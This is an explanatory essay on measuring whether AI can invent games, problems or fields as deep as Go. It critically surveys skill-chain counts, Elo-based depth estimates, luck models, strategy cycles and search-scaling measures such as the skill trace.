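# Measuring Whether AI Can Invent Deep New Games, Problems and Fields

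## What would it mean for an AI to invent a game as deep as Go?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more of the board than their opponent. The rules take a few minutes to learn. People have played the game for well over two thousand years, and professionals still study it full time. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sae Dol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had long used Go to test whether a machine could play well. Some now use it as the standard for testing whether a machine can invent a game like Go.

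The best-known statement of that test dates from the match's tenth anniversary. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis (2026) returned to the move that made the match famous, Move 37 of the second game. Professional commentators first took it for a blunder, but about a hundred moves later it turned out to have decided the game. Hassabis calls it a glimpse of what AI might do. "True original invention", he writes, would mean inventing a game "as deep and elegant, and as worthy of study as Go". A month earlier he had proposed a counterpart for physics, the "Einstein test", as the Chinese technology writer 程 (2026) recounts in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*. Invention-level capability is a convenient name for the ability to create problems, games or fields that others find worth long study, which is what Hassabis has in mind.

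In *Can AI create a new game?*, Loukides (2017) challenged AI researchers to build a program that could invent a game as interesting as chess or Go. He then said he would accept one as interesting as checkers or Othello, which is a much lower standard. He excluded games like tic-tac-toe and obvious variants of existing games.

### Playing, solving and inventing

Discussions of creative machines often conflate three abilities, which differ in how much somebody else has settled beforehand. A program that plays Go receives the rules and the definition of winning, and chooses only the moves. Move 37, though surprising, is an example of this ability. A program that solves an open problem receives a question and a standard for judging answers, and has to find a new answer. Hassabis mentions AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent that found a new way to multiply matrices; people had decided long before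 that faster matrix multiplication was worth having. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics, which people had also posed. A program that invents has to supply the question itself, and its success depends on what others then find to do with the invention.

Uzwyshyn, a commentator on Hassabis's ideas about creativity, describes three similar levels. Interpolation blends what people already know, extrapolation goes where few or no humans have gone while the rules stay fixed, and invention produces a whole new system. He classifies Move 37 as extrapolation.

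Solving and inventing overlap. Mathematicians often solve an old problem by inventing a concept that remains useful afterward. Inventing a deep game would also become a problem to solve if someone could write down a formula for depth, meaning how much there is to learn in a game before further study stops helping. A search program could then look for a set of rules that scores above, say, 1,000. So it matters a great deal whether any such formula can be trusted.

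In practice, an AI may be able to write games without being able to play them well. Julian Togelius, a researcher on games and AI then at New York University, adapted a long-running game-playing benchmark to large language models, and every model failed badly. Yet such models could write a playable game from a single prompt, as NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* reports. AI systems have improved quickly at playing since then. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments with no stated rules or goal, so a system must work out the game while playing it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test setup, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes a bigger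 test that Togelius and his colleagues had in mind, in which an AI would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store with no prior training on them and only as much practice as a human would need.

Writing a playable game on request is far easier than writing a deep one, and AI-generated research shows a similar gap. Togelius (2026) observes in *Advice for young researchers* that an AI agent can now develop its own research idea into a finished paper. In his field, the result is typically solid and "quite boring", with incremental progress on a minor problem that would once have made a respectable first paper for a doctoral student. This is one professor's impression of one field, and he expects the agents to keep improving. If he is right about the present, though, novelty is now easy to produce, and the difficulty lies in meeting the rest of Hassabis's criterion.

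Many game researchers think playing and inventing games belong together. Togelius argued in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!* (2016) that generating games is "closely coupled" with playing them, and that a system able to do both across a wide range of video games would count as intelligent by any reasonable standard. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, his more recent paper with colleagues argues that a truly intelligent system would learn new games efficiently and might also invent compelling ones. The coupling is plausible because a designer has to foresee how people will play, and a program that cannot play its own game has no way to find out whether the game is good. A small research community already works on this. WAGD's *Workshop on Automated Game Design* (2026) lists among its topics systems that design games and methods for evaluating games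 that nobody has seen before.

The human record gives less support to the link between playing games well and inventing them, since champions rarely design games. Go has no known inventor, and chess took on roughly its modern rules only in the late fifteenth century, after many generations of players had modified it. If Hassabis's test is read strictly, hardly any individual person has passed it. That makes it a poor definition of human-level ability, though it may still be a useful target for systems that already beat people at so much else.

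### New, deep, elegant, worth study

Hassabis packs four requirements into one sentence, and they are not equally easy to measure.

Comparing a game's rules with every set on file can't establish whether the game is new, because rules can differ on paper and still make the same game. Suppose two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. If the nine numbers are arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, the game is tic-tac-toe. Changing one rule can also change all the strategy. Loukides wanted something "completely, shockingly new" and doubted that a program starting from simple rules would get beyond modifying a game it already had. Judging whether a program has done so requires looking at how the games play.

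Depth looks the most measurable of the four because learning affects results. People who have learned more beat people who have learned less. The number of possible positions is a bad guide to depth. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰, by Hassabis's figure, and chess about 10⁴⁴, according to *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025). But if two players filled a Go board with stones in any order and then tossed a coin to decide who won, their game would have about as many positions as Go and nothing to learn. In Nim, players take matchsticks from several heaps. The heaps can be any size, yet a short arithmetical rule always gives the right move. Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026) describes a study that used Nim for this reason and found that learning from patterns was not enough to master it. So a game can be hard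 for one kind of learner and leave almost nothing to learn for another that has found the rule. This makes it difficult to judge a game's depth by how much a program struggles with it.

The core of elegance is fairly clear, and the game designer Frank Lantz describes it in *Why No AI Games?*. He traces the fun of games to a few seemingly trivial constraints that interact to produce endless complexity. Games built around language models have disappointed him because, he thinks, starting from a mass of complexity bypasses this process. One could try to measure elegance by dividing a game's depth by the length of its rules. That would require a separate measure of depth, and the length would depend on the vocabulary used to write the rules. "Surround a group to capture it" takes one line in a language that has a word for surrounding, but a dozen without it.

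The last criterion, being worth study, is the hardest to measure directly. Loukides suspected that defining "interesting" might be "the human heart of the problem". Go meets this criterion because of what people have done with the game for centuries, and a new game has no such record. A deep game can also be tedious or too slow, or fail to catch on because of who happens to try it first. A measurement made now can at most help predict whether people will still care about a game in twenty years.

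### Why researchers test this on games

Inventing a game is a much smaller thing than inventing a branch of science, but it became the standard example mostly because games are convenient. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) describes games as fast, cheap and controlled environments that simulate aspects of the real world. The rules of a board game fit in a short file, every game ends with an undisputed result, and a computer can play thousands of games in the time a person needs for one. Nobody can run a new field of mathematics a thousand times to see how it turns out. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, DeepMind's Moufarek and Bolton (2026) write of "constrained yet rich worlds", a combination that matters because a world can easily have one of these qualities without the other.

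Games also come with a long record of human judgement. *AI simulation helps calculate the rules of an unknown Roman board game* (Antiquity, 2026) notes that almost all cultures have played board games since at least the Bronze Age. We can check a proposed measure of depth against this record by seeing, for example, whether it ranks Go above tic-tac-toe. But the record is biased, because some of a game's apparent merit may be its social standing. Togelius (2022) points out that chess became AI's test case partly because it was easy to simulate and, perhaps more importantly, because it was respectable, since important people had played it for a very long time.

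### The basic tools

To a program, a game consists of states, moves and outcomes. A state is everything that matters about the current situation, which in tic-tac-toe means the marks on the nine squares and whose turn it is. The rules fix which moves are legal in each state, which state each move leads to, and which states end the game and with what result. The possible continuations form a tree that branches at every move. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, and 35 choices at each of 80 turns make about 10¹²³ different games, too many for any computer to examine.

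**Random play**, in which both sides pick legal moves at random, is the way to test a game that takes the least computation. It shows whether games end, how long they last and whether one side has a large advantage, but the results can mislead. The first player wins nearly 60% of random games of tic-tac-toe, while two competent players always draw.

In **self-play**, a program plays against copies of itself to learn or test a game. AlphaGo first studied games by human experts, then played hundreds of thousands of games against itself, strengthening whatever had led to wins. Its successor AlphaGo Zero skipped the human games and began from random play. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and through millions of practice games it discovered strategies that took humans millennia to develop, according to MIT Technology Review. A new game has no human experts, so a program will probably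 have to teach itself the game if anyone is to see it played well soon after its creation.

**Monte Carlo tree search** (MCTS) picks moves by simulating many continuations, and in its basic form it needs to know nothing about a game except the rules. Each simulation starts from the current position. The program first walks down the part of the tree it has already explored, choosing a promising move at each step, and then adds one new position at the end of the walk. From there it plays the game out, in the simplest version at random, and it records the result at every position it passed through. When its time is up it usually makes the move it has tried most often. Everything depends on what counts as promising, and a common rule takes the move with the highest value of

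w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

Here n is how often the program has tried the move, w is how many of those tries it won, N is how often it has visited the position, and c is a constant, often about 1.4. The first term is higher for moves that have won more of their tries, and the second is higher for moves that have been tried less. Suppose one move has won 6 simulations out of 10 and another has won 1 out of 2, so that N is 12. Their values are about 1.30 and 2.06, so the program tries the second move next despite its lower win rate. More simulations usually mean stronger play, so a researcher can make players of different strengths for an unfamiliar game by changing the number of simulations.

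**Elo ratings** put such players on a scale. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system for chess, and only the difference between two ratings has any meaning. If player A's rating is D points above player B's, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is 0.64, so A should win about 64% of games if there are no draws. A lead of 200 points gives 76% and a lead of 400 gives 91%. After each game the players' ratings move up or down according to how far the result differed from E. The system assumes that strength lies along a single line, which is false for some sets of players. If A regularly beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, all three can end up with the same rating and the numbers will predict none of their games.

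A **game description language** is a formal language for writing down the rules of many different games so that a program can read, play and change them. In the one that Stanford University's logic group developed, a description lists the players and the starting state, then gives logical rules for which moves are legal, what each move changes, when the game ends and what payoff each player receives. The language was used for general game playing, in which a program must play whatever game it is given, without preparing for that game in particular. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that AlphaZero is less general than these programs because people had to design its input and output layers by hand, whereas general game players generate theirs from the description of the rules. A game description language also suits a program that invents games,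 because changing a line of the rules makes another game, and a computer can work through a great many of them.

The AI then needs a way to tell good games from bad ones, and for this it can use a **proxy**, a quantity that it can compute and that stands in for the quality we care about. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019), a paper about a software system for playing and studying games, lists enjoyment, variety of content, strategic depth and expected playing time among the things a general measure of games should assess. A program can find the playing time by running the game. It can't measure enjoyment directly, so it has to count something else, such as how often games end in a draw or how early one side gets a decisive lead. These are sensible things to count. Loukides remarks that new games are prone to becoming one-sided very early or petering out into an obvious draw, and a few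 thousand simulated games will expose many of the worst cases. But the coin-toss game on the Go board would pass both checks, because it never ends in a draw and nobody is ahead until the coin lands.

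## Can depth be counted in levels of skill?

Nobody can get better at the coin-toss game on the Go board. This suggests a more direct test of depth, which is to count the levels of skill a game has room for, if players at each level must reliably beat those at the level below. By this count, chess evidently has many levels and the coin-toss game has only one.

Bill Robertie, a former world backgammon champion, turned this idea into a procedure in The Gammon Press' *Comparing Games of Skill and Chance* (2014). It starts with the best player in the world, then moves to someone whom that player beats 75% of the time, then to someone whom that second player beats 75% of the time, and so on down to an absolute beginner. The number of steps is the game's "complexity number". Chess ratings run from about 2800 down to a theoretical zero, and a player rated 200 points higher wins about 75% of the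 time, so chess has a complexity number of 14.

*Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (Cauwet, Teytaud and colleagues, 2015) formally defines a game's depth relative to a set of players. The depth is the length of the longest list of players from that set in which each beats the next at least 60% of the time. Such a list is a **skill chain**.

The definition needs a restricted set of players, because without one the chains become absurdly long. Imagine a million hopeless Go players, each with a number. They use their first stones to spell out their numbers in code, and whoever has the higher number resigns. Each of them beats the next every time, so the chain is a million players long, and none of them can play Go. Cauwet and colleagues conclude that depth makes no sense unless one limits who may play, for instance to humans or to programs that play in a reasonable way. (They also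 concede that a trivial contest, such as who was born first, can score as very deep.)

### From levels to Elo points

The same researchers proposed a second measure, **playing-level complexity**, which is the Elo rating of the strongest player in a set minus the rating of the weakest. Rearranging Elo's formula gives the rating difference D that corresponds to a win rate q:

D = 400 × log₁₀(q / (1 − q))

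At 60% the odds are 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, so one level is worth about 70 Elo points. If the set contains a player at every rating, dividing its playing-level complexity by 70 gives the number of steps in the longest skill chain. (The chain has one more player than it has steps, which matters little for deep games.)

The conversion assumes that steps add up. Under the Elo model, if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A's odds against C are 1.5 × 1.5, which means a win rate of 69%. Real games may not follow this pattern. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, proved that Elo scores can fail to recover the true order of strength even in some simple games where such an order exists. Cauwet and colleagues found a related problem when they calculated playing-level complexity in two ways, first by adding up the steps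 between neighbouring players and then from the strongest player's results against the weakest. The two values should be equal, but they differed in the experiments. Cauwet and colleagues prefer adding up the steps, which comes closer to the depth counts.

The table below compares their estimates for well-known games with Robertie's. Their estimates are lower bounds pieced together from rating lists, mailing-list posts and Robertie's article. Robertie says that chess, backgammon and no-limit hold'em are the only games on his list in which he has real experience.

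| Game | Depth, 2015 estimates (at least) | Robertie's complexity number |
|---|---|---|
| Go, 19×19 | 40 | 40 |
| Chess | 16 | 14 |
| Go, 9×9 | 14 | – |
| Chinese chess | 14 | – |
| Shogi | 11 | – |
| Scrabble | – | 10 |
| League of Legends | 10 | – |
| Checkers | 8 | 8 |
| Backgammon | 4 | 8 |
| Magic: The Gathering | 3 | – |
| Urban Rivals | 3 | – |
| Poker | 1 | 8 (no-limit hold'em) |

The order looks sensible, with Go on top and poker near the bottom. The numbers themselves are much less solid.

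### What the threshold does

Several depth estimates in the 2015 paper can't have been made with the 60% threshold it uses to define depth. For Go on the small 9×9 board, Cauwet and colleagues took ratings from a server where programs play each other and found a range of roughly 2,200 Elo points between a random player and the best program. At 70 points a level, that makes about 31 levels, but they report 14.

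Recomputing the levels for the four games with a stated Elo range suggests what happened. A level is about 147 Elo points if the stronger player is expected to score 70%, and about 191 if the expected score is 75%.

| Game | Elo range | Levels at 60% | Levels at 70% | Levels at 75% | Reported depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 2,300 | 32.7 | 15.6 | 12.1 | 16 |
| Go, 9×9 | 2,200 | 31.2 | 14.9 | 11.5 | 14 |
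| League of Legends | 1,650 | 23.4 | 11.2 | 8.6 | 10 |
| Urban Rivals | 550 | 7.8 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 3 |

The reported depths match a threshold somewhere between 70% and 75%. Robertie used that range in an earlier version of his article, which survives in a newsgroup thread, Perry's *Which game is more skillful* (1999). The choice within this range matters, because lowering the threshold from 75% to 70% adds almost a third to any count.

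Cauwet and colleagues based the figure of 40 for full-size Go on a count by S. Ravera, who sorted European Go players into 13 classes, each beating the next 75% of the time. They multiplied by 2.7 to convert this to a 60% threshold, got 35, and settled on 40 because finer classes would probably add a few more. The table therefore makes Go look two and a half times as deep as chess by comparing a 60% count for Go with something like a 70% count for chess. At 60% for both, Go has 35 to 40 levels and chess has about 33. At 75%, both have 12, since Ravera's 13 classes are 12 steps apart from bottom to top. Robertie's 40 for Go is supposed to be a 75% count, which would make it about three times Ravera's, and he doesn't say how he arrived at it. These figures are weak evidence that Go is deeper than chess, though it may well be.

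The count also depends on which players mark the bottom and top of the scale. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024) use the same 200-point steps as Robertie but start from an adult beginner at 600, so they count 11 levels up to the world champion where he counts 14. Chess engines add another four levels above the champion under the same rules, so any count made today is only a lower bound on the number of levels the game allows.

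A newly invented game has no players, so a researcher who wants to count its levels has to supply programs. The count can then depend mostly on which programs are chosen. In one experiment, Cauwet and colleagues used 15 versions of a Go program, running from 50 to 750 simulations per move. These gave 9×9 Go a range of 349 points, or about 5 levels at 60%, compared with 31 from the server's ratings. With the same 15 programs, a variant called Killall-Go, in which White wins by keeping a single stone alive, had a range of 1,382 to 1,690 points, depending on how the players set the handicap. That would make it four or five times as deep as Go. But with a fixed handicap of four stones, about 417 of the 1,382 points came from a single step, where the program with 550 simulations heavily beat the one with 500. Cauwet and colleagues call the result unstable.

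It is safer to compare two versions of one game using the same set of programs. Chinese Dark Chess is a relative of Chinese chess in which the pieces start face down, normally on a 4×8 board. Cauwet and colleagues made a larger version by putting two boards side by side and using two sets of pieces. They ran MCTS programs with 300 to 25,000 simulations against a fixed opponent. The Elo range rose from 271 points in the original game to 324 in the larger one, or from 3.84 levels to 4.60 at the 60% threshold. They call the larger game "much deeper", which overstates a gain of about three quarters of a level.

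NoGo, a game on a Go board where capturing is illegal, gives better evidence that board size matters. Seven MCTS programs spanned 186 points on a 5×5 board and 263 on 6×6. On 7×7, the four weakest of those programs alone spanned 305. The researchers report a similar rise for the connection game Y, but they tested an extra, stronger program on the larger board, which would have widened the range anyway.

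### What luck does

Backgammon has a depth of 4 in one column of the first table and 8 in the other, and poker has 1 and 8. Much of the gap may come from what counts as a contest. Robertie wanted every contest to last about as long as a tournament chess game, four to five hours, so in backgammon he counts a whole 25-point match. A player who beats another in 55% of single games has a lead of 35 Elo points. In a best-of-25 series, the same player wins about 69% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of about 140, even though neither player's skill has changed. The number of levels therefore depends on the format of play as much as on the rules.

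Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, deal with luck by making it a separate quantity, which they estimate together with depth from records of who beat whom. Each player i has a score sᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−β(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

One can read this as a contest decided by a coin toss with probability α and by skill otherwise. Jerdee and Newman scale the scores so that a typical pair of players differs by 1. The parameter β is then the number of levels between them, where a player one level above another wins 73% of the contests that skill decides. They use a typical pair rather than the best and worst players because the gap between the best and worst grows with the sample, even if the game stays the same.

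The formula also shows that a plain count can be badly wrong. Even the best player loses at least a share α/2 of all contests. If α is above one half, nobody can beat anybody 75% of the time, so Robertie's count for a single contest is zero, however much there is to learn about the game. With a 60% threshold, the same happens once α passes 0.8.

Jerdee and Newman fitted the model to 15 sets of records. The sports and games had low depths: Scrabble 0.7, basketball 1.0, online chess 1.2, tennis 1.4, international soccer 1.7 and the video game Super Smash Bros. Melee 1.8. Human hierarchies were deeper, with 3.5 for friendships in a US school, where a student scored a win when named as a friend by someone they had not named. Animal hierarchies were deeper still, from 6 for vervet monkeys to 26 for mice and about 100 for hyenas. When the researchers held back a fifth of the results, their model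 predicted them at least as well as every alternative they tested.

For the same mouse fights, the estimated depth is 26.5 if the model includes a term for luck and 2.1 if it doesn't. Both versions imply that the stronger of a typical pair of mice wins nearly nine times in ten, but they explain the losses differently. In the model with luck, the ranking is very steep and about a quarter of fights are coin tosses, while in the model without it, the mice are fairly close in strength. A method that ignores luck could underrate a deep game in the same way.

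The results for games are less useful, since soccer is surely not deeper than chess in the sense that matters here. The chess data come from a sample of people who had each played at least 200 games on one website. The best and worst of them were about 4 levels apart, whereas the full range of 2,300 Elo points would give about 13 levels at the same threshold. Jerdee and Newman suspect that sports and games look shallow because people like even matches and arrange to have them, and they call β the "depth of competition" to make clear that it isn't a property of the game alone. Their luck estimates for games are weak too. Chess has no dice or cards and still gets an α of 0.07, against 0.09 for Scrabble, and for most of the games the data can't rule out zero. When most contests are close, it is hard to distinguish luck from evenly matched players with this model.

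Treating luck as one fixed number per game is a simplification. Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *Seeding for Success*, fixed the shuffle or the dice in advance, had MCTS programs play the same deal 1,000 times, and repeated this for 200 deals in each of 15 tabletop games. If the deals don't matter, the first player should win about equally often in all of them. In Connect Four, which has no chance element, the win rates hardly varied. In their very short version of poker, some deals were unwinnable. In nearly every game, the deal mattered more as the players improved, because a strong player does not waste good cards. The board game Catan seemed to involve no luck when weak programs played it, but with better ones the first player's chance of winning ranged from 4% to 56%, depending on the board and dice. So in a game with luck, results between two strong players may depend mostly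 on the deal, and a count of levels will tend to miss differences in skill near the top.

Many countries regulate games of chance, so lawyers have a practical interest in distinguishing them from games of skill. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) proposed judging games by how widely players' Elo ratings spread, with an artificial "50%-chess" as the dividing line. By this test, most popular online games, including poker, are games of chance. Poker players can still have a great deal to learn, even though the test may settle the legal question.

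### What one ladder leaves out

A ladder of skill levels, such as the Elo scale, cannot represent cycles like the one in rock-paper-scissors. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that such cycles occur among Go programs and in the records of human chess. If they dominated every game, counting levels would not work.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that in the games people like to play, cycles occur mostly among strategies of middling strength. If all the ways of playing a game are plotted with stronger ones higher up, and the width at each height shows how much cycling there is, they expect the shape to resemble a spinning top. The few strategies at the bottom lose to everything. In the middle, many styles beat one another in circles, and toward the tip the cycles become rarer until better play simply wins.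 They reason that an enjoyable game needs a sense of progress, which gives the top its height, and a variety of styles, which gives it width.

To measure the shape, the researchers built about 1,000 programs for each of eight small games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The programs used MCTS or a search that looks a fixed number of moves ahead, at various strengths, and some of them tried to lose. Every program played every other. The researchers then sorted the programs by a method called Nash clustering, which treats choosing a program as a move in a larger game and finds the mixture of programs that no single program can beat on average. The programs in that mixture formed the top cluster. The researchers removed them, found the next such mixture, and continued until no programs were left. A perfectly ordered set of players gives clusters of one player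 each, while rock-paper-scissors gives a single cluster of three, so the size of a cluster shows how much cycling there is at that level of skill.

In all eight games, the clusters were largest in the middle and shrank toward both ends. The same was true of a ninth case, the 900 agents that DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II. Several games that theorists invented for study did not show this pattern. In Blotto, where two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, the clusters kept growing toward the top.

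This is decent evidence for small games, with some reservations. The spinning top's lower point comes partly from programs that played to lose. The StarCraft agents came from training that matched new agents against old ones, and Czarnecki and colleagues accept that their data describe that training as much as the game. The test included Go, Hex and Quoridor only on 3×3 or 4×4 boards, and it did not include chess.

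Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, found the same bulge in human play. They drew on more than a billion online chess games and found the most cycling at ratings of about 1300 to 1700. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for Chinese chess. Sanjaya and colleagues add that most players are stuck at those ratings, and suggest that the cycles hold them back. That is possible, but most players would be somewhere in the middle of the scale anyway, so the overlap doesn't show that cycles keep them there. Results for strong programs roughly match the theory. Omidshafiei, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games*, found that versions of AlphaGo fall into a clear order of strength, while agents playing simulated soccer formed a more complicated pattern.

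The definition of the skill chain only requires each player to beat the next one on the list, so cycles can inflate a game's depth. Rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, so rock-paper-scissors has a chain of three players, the same depth as the estimate for Magic: The Gathering. A version with 101 gestures arranged in a circle, each beating the 50 that follow it, would have a depth of 101, far above Go, though there would still be nothing to learn. Its playing-level complexity would be zero, because every gesture does equally well overall and gets the same rating. Requiring each player to beat everyone further down the list would partly repair the definition. It would cut the chain to 2 for the ordinary game and 51 for the large one, but the large game would still have a greater depth than Go.

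Cycles can also add to a game's depth. Two games may both have 14 levels, one with a single sensible style at each level and the other with dozens, each needing its own answer. The second game has more to learn, but counting levels gives both the same score. Czarnecki and colleagues have some evidence that this breadth makes a game harder to learn. They simulated a learner that kept a small collection of opponents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with a player that could beat the collection on average. With a small collection, the learner kept cycling through the same strategies. In almost all of the real games, it reached the best strategies once the collection was large enough to cover the styles at its level. In the purely ordered game they used for comparison, a single opponent was enough.

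## Can depth be measured by how far extra thinking or practice pays?

A count of levels also leaves out the work needed to get from one level to the next. A player might climb all ten levels of one game in an afternoon and need ten years to reach the tenth level of another. A second family of measures accounts for this work. Researchers plot how well a player does against the resources the player uses, such as search time, memory or practice, and judge depth by the shape of the curve.

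The idea comes mostly from *Depth in Strategic Games* by Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues (2017). They ask whether games have a well-defined property that matches what designers and players mean by strategic depth, and they call their candidate **d**. A game has a lot of d if it has a long **strategy ladder**, a ranked sequence of partial solutions that come closer to perfect play as the player puts in more thinking or practice.

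Lantz and colleagues define a strategy as a complete procedure for choosing moves, including when to search ahead, how to evaluate a position and which rules of thumb to apply. The resources it requires could be measured by the number of operations, the working memory or the length of the shortest program that carries it out. Its strength could be measured by how often it wins or how good its moves are. The curve shows the strength of the best strategy at each level of resources, with resources on the horizontal axis and strength on the vertical.

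For tic-tac-toe, the curve rises quickly to perfect play and then stays flat, because a few short rules are enough never to lose. If a game is too chaotic for any practical strategy to help, the curve stays at the bottom, and someone who has studied for a month does no better than someone moving at random. For chess, the curve has kept climbing as far as anyone has followed it. Browne (2018), in *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games*, draws the same three shapes and prefers a steady climb, where players see some simple strategies immediately and find harder ones as they play more.

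Lantz and colleagues think that games with little d fail because their best available strategies are simple. The strategy may be "one weird trick", like the arithmetical rule for Nim. It may also be pure search, where only calculating further ahead helps. They say that such games don't feel deep or support lifelong learning. Rules of thumb can replace some of the search only if the game is partly orderly. One example, from the game designer Raph Koster's *Depth and Design* (2018), is "control the center", which tells a player to stay in one region of the possible positions. Players soon reach perfect play if a game has too much order, and no rule of thumb works if it has too little.

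### Many positions, little to learn

A game can have many possible positions without being deep, as the coin-toss game showed. *Solvability In Games*, an essay on game design, gives the example of tic-tac-toe on a 200×200 board. Each square can be empty or hold an X or an O, so there are about 10¹⁹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements, far more than there are positions in Go. But if three in a row still wins, the first player can force a win on their third move.

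*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) arranges ten games by difficulty and treats the number of positions and the existence of a short perfect strategy as separate properties. A player can play tic-tac-toe perfectly by following a short list of tactics in order of priority, but nobody knows a compact rule for perfect play in Connect Four or chess.

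Browne suggests judging depth relative to complexity. The Maori game Mu Torere has only 46 legal positions, so we should expect it to have fewer strategies than Go. This is a fair way to compare how much designers got out of their materials, but it measures something closer to elegance than to depth, since players may still learn everything in a tiny game within a week, even if it has a lot to learn for its size.

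*On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) defines strategic depth in almost the opposite way to d, as the number of moves at which a player must choose between several equally good options. Moves with only one best option don't count, because finding that option is a matter of computation. By this definition, a chess ending with a single winning move at every turn has no strategic depth, even if a grandmaster needs hours to find each one.

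### Doubling the search

The quickest practical measure is the **skill trace**, which Browne introduced in *Quickly Detecting Skill Trace in Games* (2022) and explained in a talk, *Measuring Games* (2022). He wants to reconstruct ancient games whose rules are partly lost. Since this can leave hundreds of candidate rule sets even after historians have ruled out most of them, he needs a score within seconds or minutes. The procedure has four steps:

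1. Two copies of the same MCTS program play a match of up to 100 games. The weaker copy gets one simulation for each legal move, and the stronger copy gets two.
2. Both budgets double and the copies play again, and this continues until time runs out.
3. Browne plots the stronger copy's results against the number of doublings and fits a straight line. He leaves out the first match, because a program that has tried each move only once is choosing more or less at random.
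4. He extends the line by one more doubling and reads off y, the advantage it predicts for the stronger copy.

The score is

SP = y + (1 − y) × |A|

where |A| is the area under the plot, on a scale where an even match counts as 0 and winning every game counts as 1. If y is 0.6 and the area is 0.5, the score is 0.8. The second term matters for simple games. In tic-tac-toe both copies soon play perfectly, so y is close to zero, but the stronger copy's early wins still earn the game a small score.

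Browne tested the method on Last Chance Saloon, in which players fill a board with pieces and then roll a die to decide who wins. Extra search didn't improve results, and the skill trace was flat at zero. The game is nearly the same as the coin-toss game on the Go board, so the skill trace can detect the lack of depth in a game that would pass a check for draws and early leads.

The method assumes that extra search can substitute for extra knowledge. Browne says the trace detects positions that mislead a shallow search but not a deeper one. People handle such positions by learning strategies, so he takes the trace as a sign that a game has room for strategies, though it doesn't identify any. But a game of pure search could also have an excellent trace, and Lantz and colleagues would say it has a low d.

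Browne also warns that the result depends on the search time. In 20 seconds, the tic-tac-toe programs reached more than 200,000 simulations per legal move. The weaker chess program reached 16 per legal move in four hours, and the weaker full-size Go program reached 4 in twelve hours. A Go position has about 200 legal moves, so in the last match one program ran roughly 800 simulations and the other roughly 1,600. The trace for Go therefore covers only a small part of the improvement that more search could bring.

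The result depends on which part of the curve is measured, because the curve is often not straight. Althoefer (2010), in *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo*, ran similar tests with a simpler program that plays k random games for each legal move and picks the move with the best results. In the connection game ConHex, the side with k = 2 scored 63% of the points against k = 1. The stronger side's share rose to 79% for 32 against 16, then fell to 55% for 1,024 against 512. Althoefer explains that both sides play poorly when k is very small, and about as well as the method allows when k is very large.

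A straight line fitted to the ConHex results up to 32 against 16, leaving out the first match as Browne does, predicts nearly 84% for the next doubling. A line fitted to all the results predicts about 60% for the doubling after the last. Browne's MCTS programs may produce a flatter hump, but a score that depends on extending a line will always be sensitive to which result is the last one included in the fit.

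### When the curve and the skill chain disagree

Suppose an AI has invented two games, Ash and Birch, and researchers test both with MCTS programs. The win rates below are hypothetical, and the Elo gaps are calculated from them.

| Simulations per move | Ash: stronger side wins | Elo gap | Birch: stronger side wins | Elo gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 v. 100 | 85% | 301 | 60% | 70 |
| 400 v. 200 | 80% | 241 | 61% | 78 |
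| 800 v. 400 | 70% | 147 | 62% | 85 |
| 1,600 v. 800 | 55% | 35 | 63% | 92 |
| 3,200 v. 1,600 | 50% | 0 | 64% | 100 |
| 6,400 v. 3,200 | 50% | 0 | 65% | 108 |
| Total | | 724 | | 533 |

At about 70 Elo points per level, Ash has ten levels and Birch has between seven and eight, provided that programs with in-between budgets fill the gaps. Ash is therefore deeper by the skill chain. Birch is deeper by the curves, because each doubling of search has helped more than the one before, while in Ash further search stopped helping at 1,600 simulations. By Browne's line, the next doubling would give a 66% win rate in Birch and no advantage in Ash.

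Which game has more to learn depends on what happens beyond 6,400 simulations. If each doubling in Birch continues to give the stronger side 65%, two more doublings will put it ahead on levels too. If Birch's gains stop at 6,400, Ash is the deeper game. The skill chain measures the total gains so far, while the end of the curve is a forecast of further gains that may be wrong.

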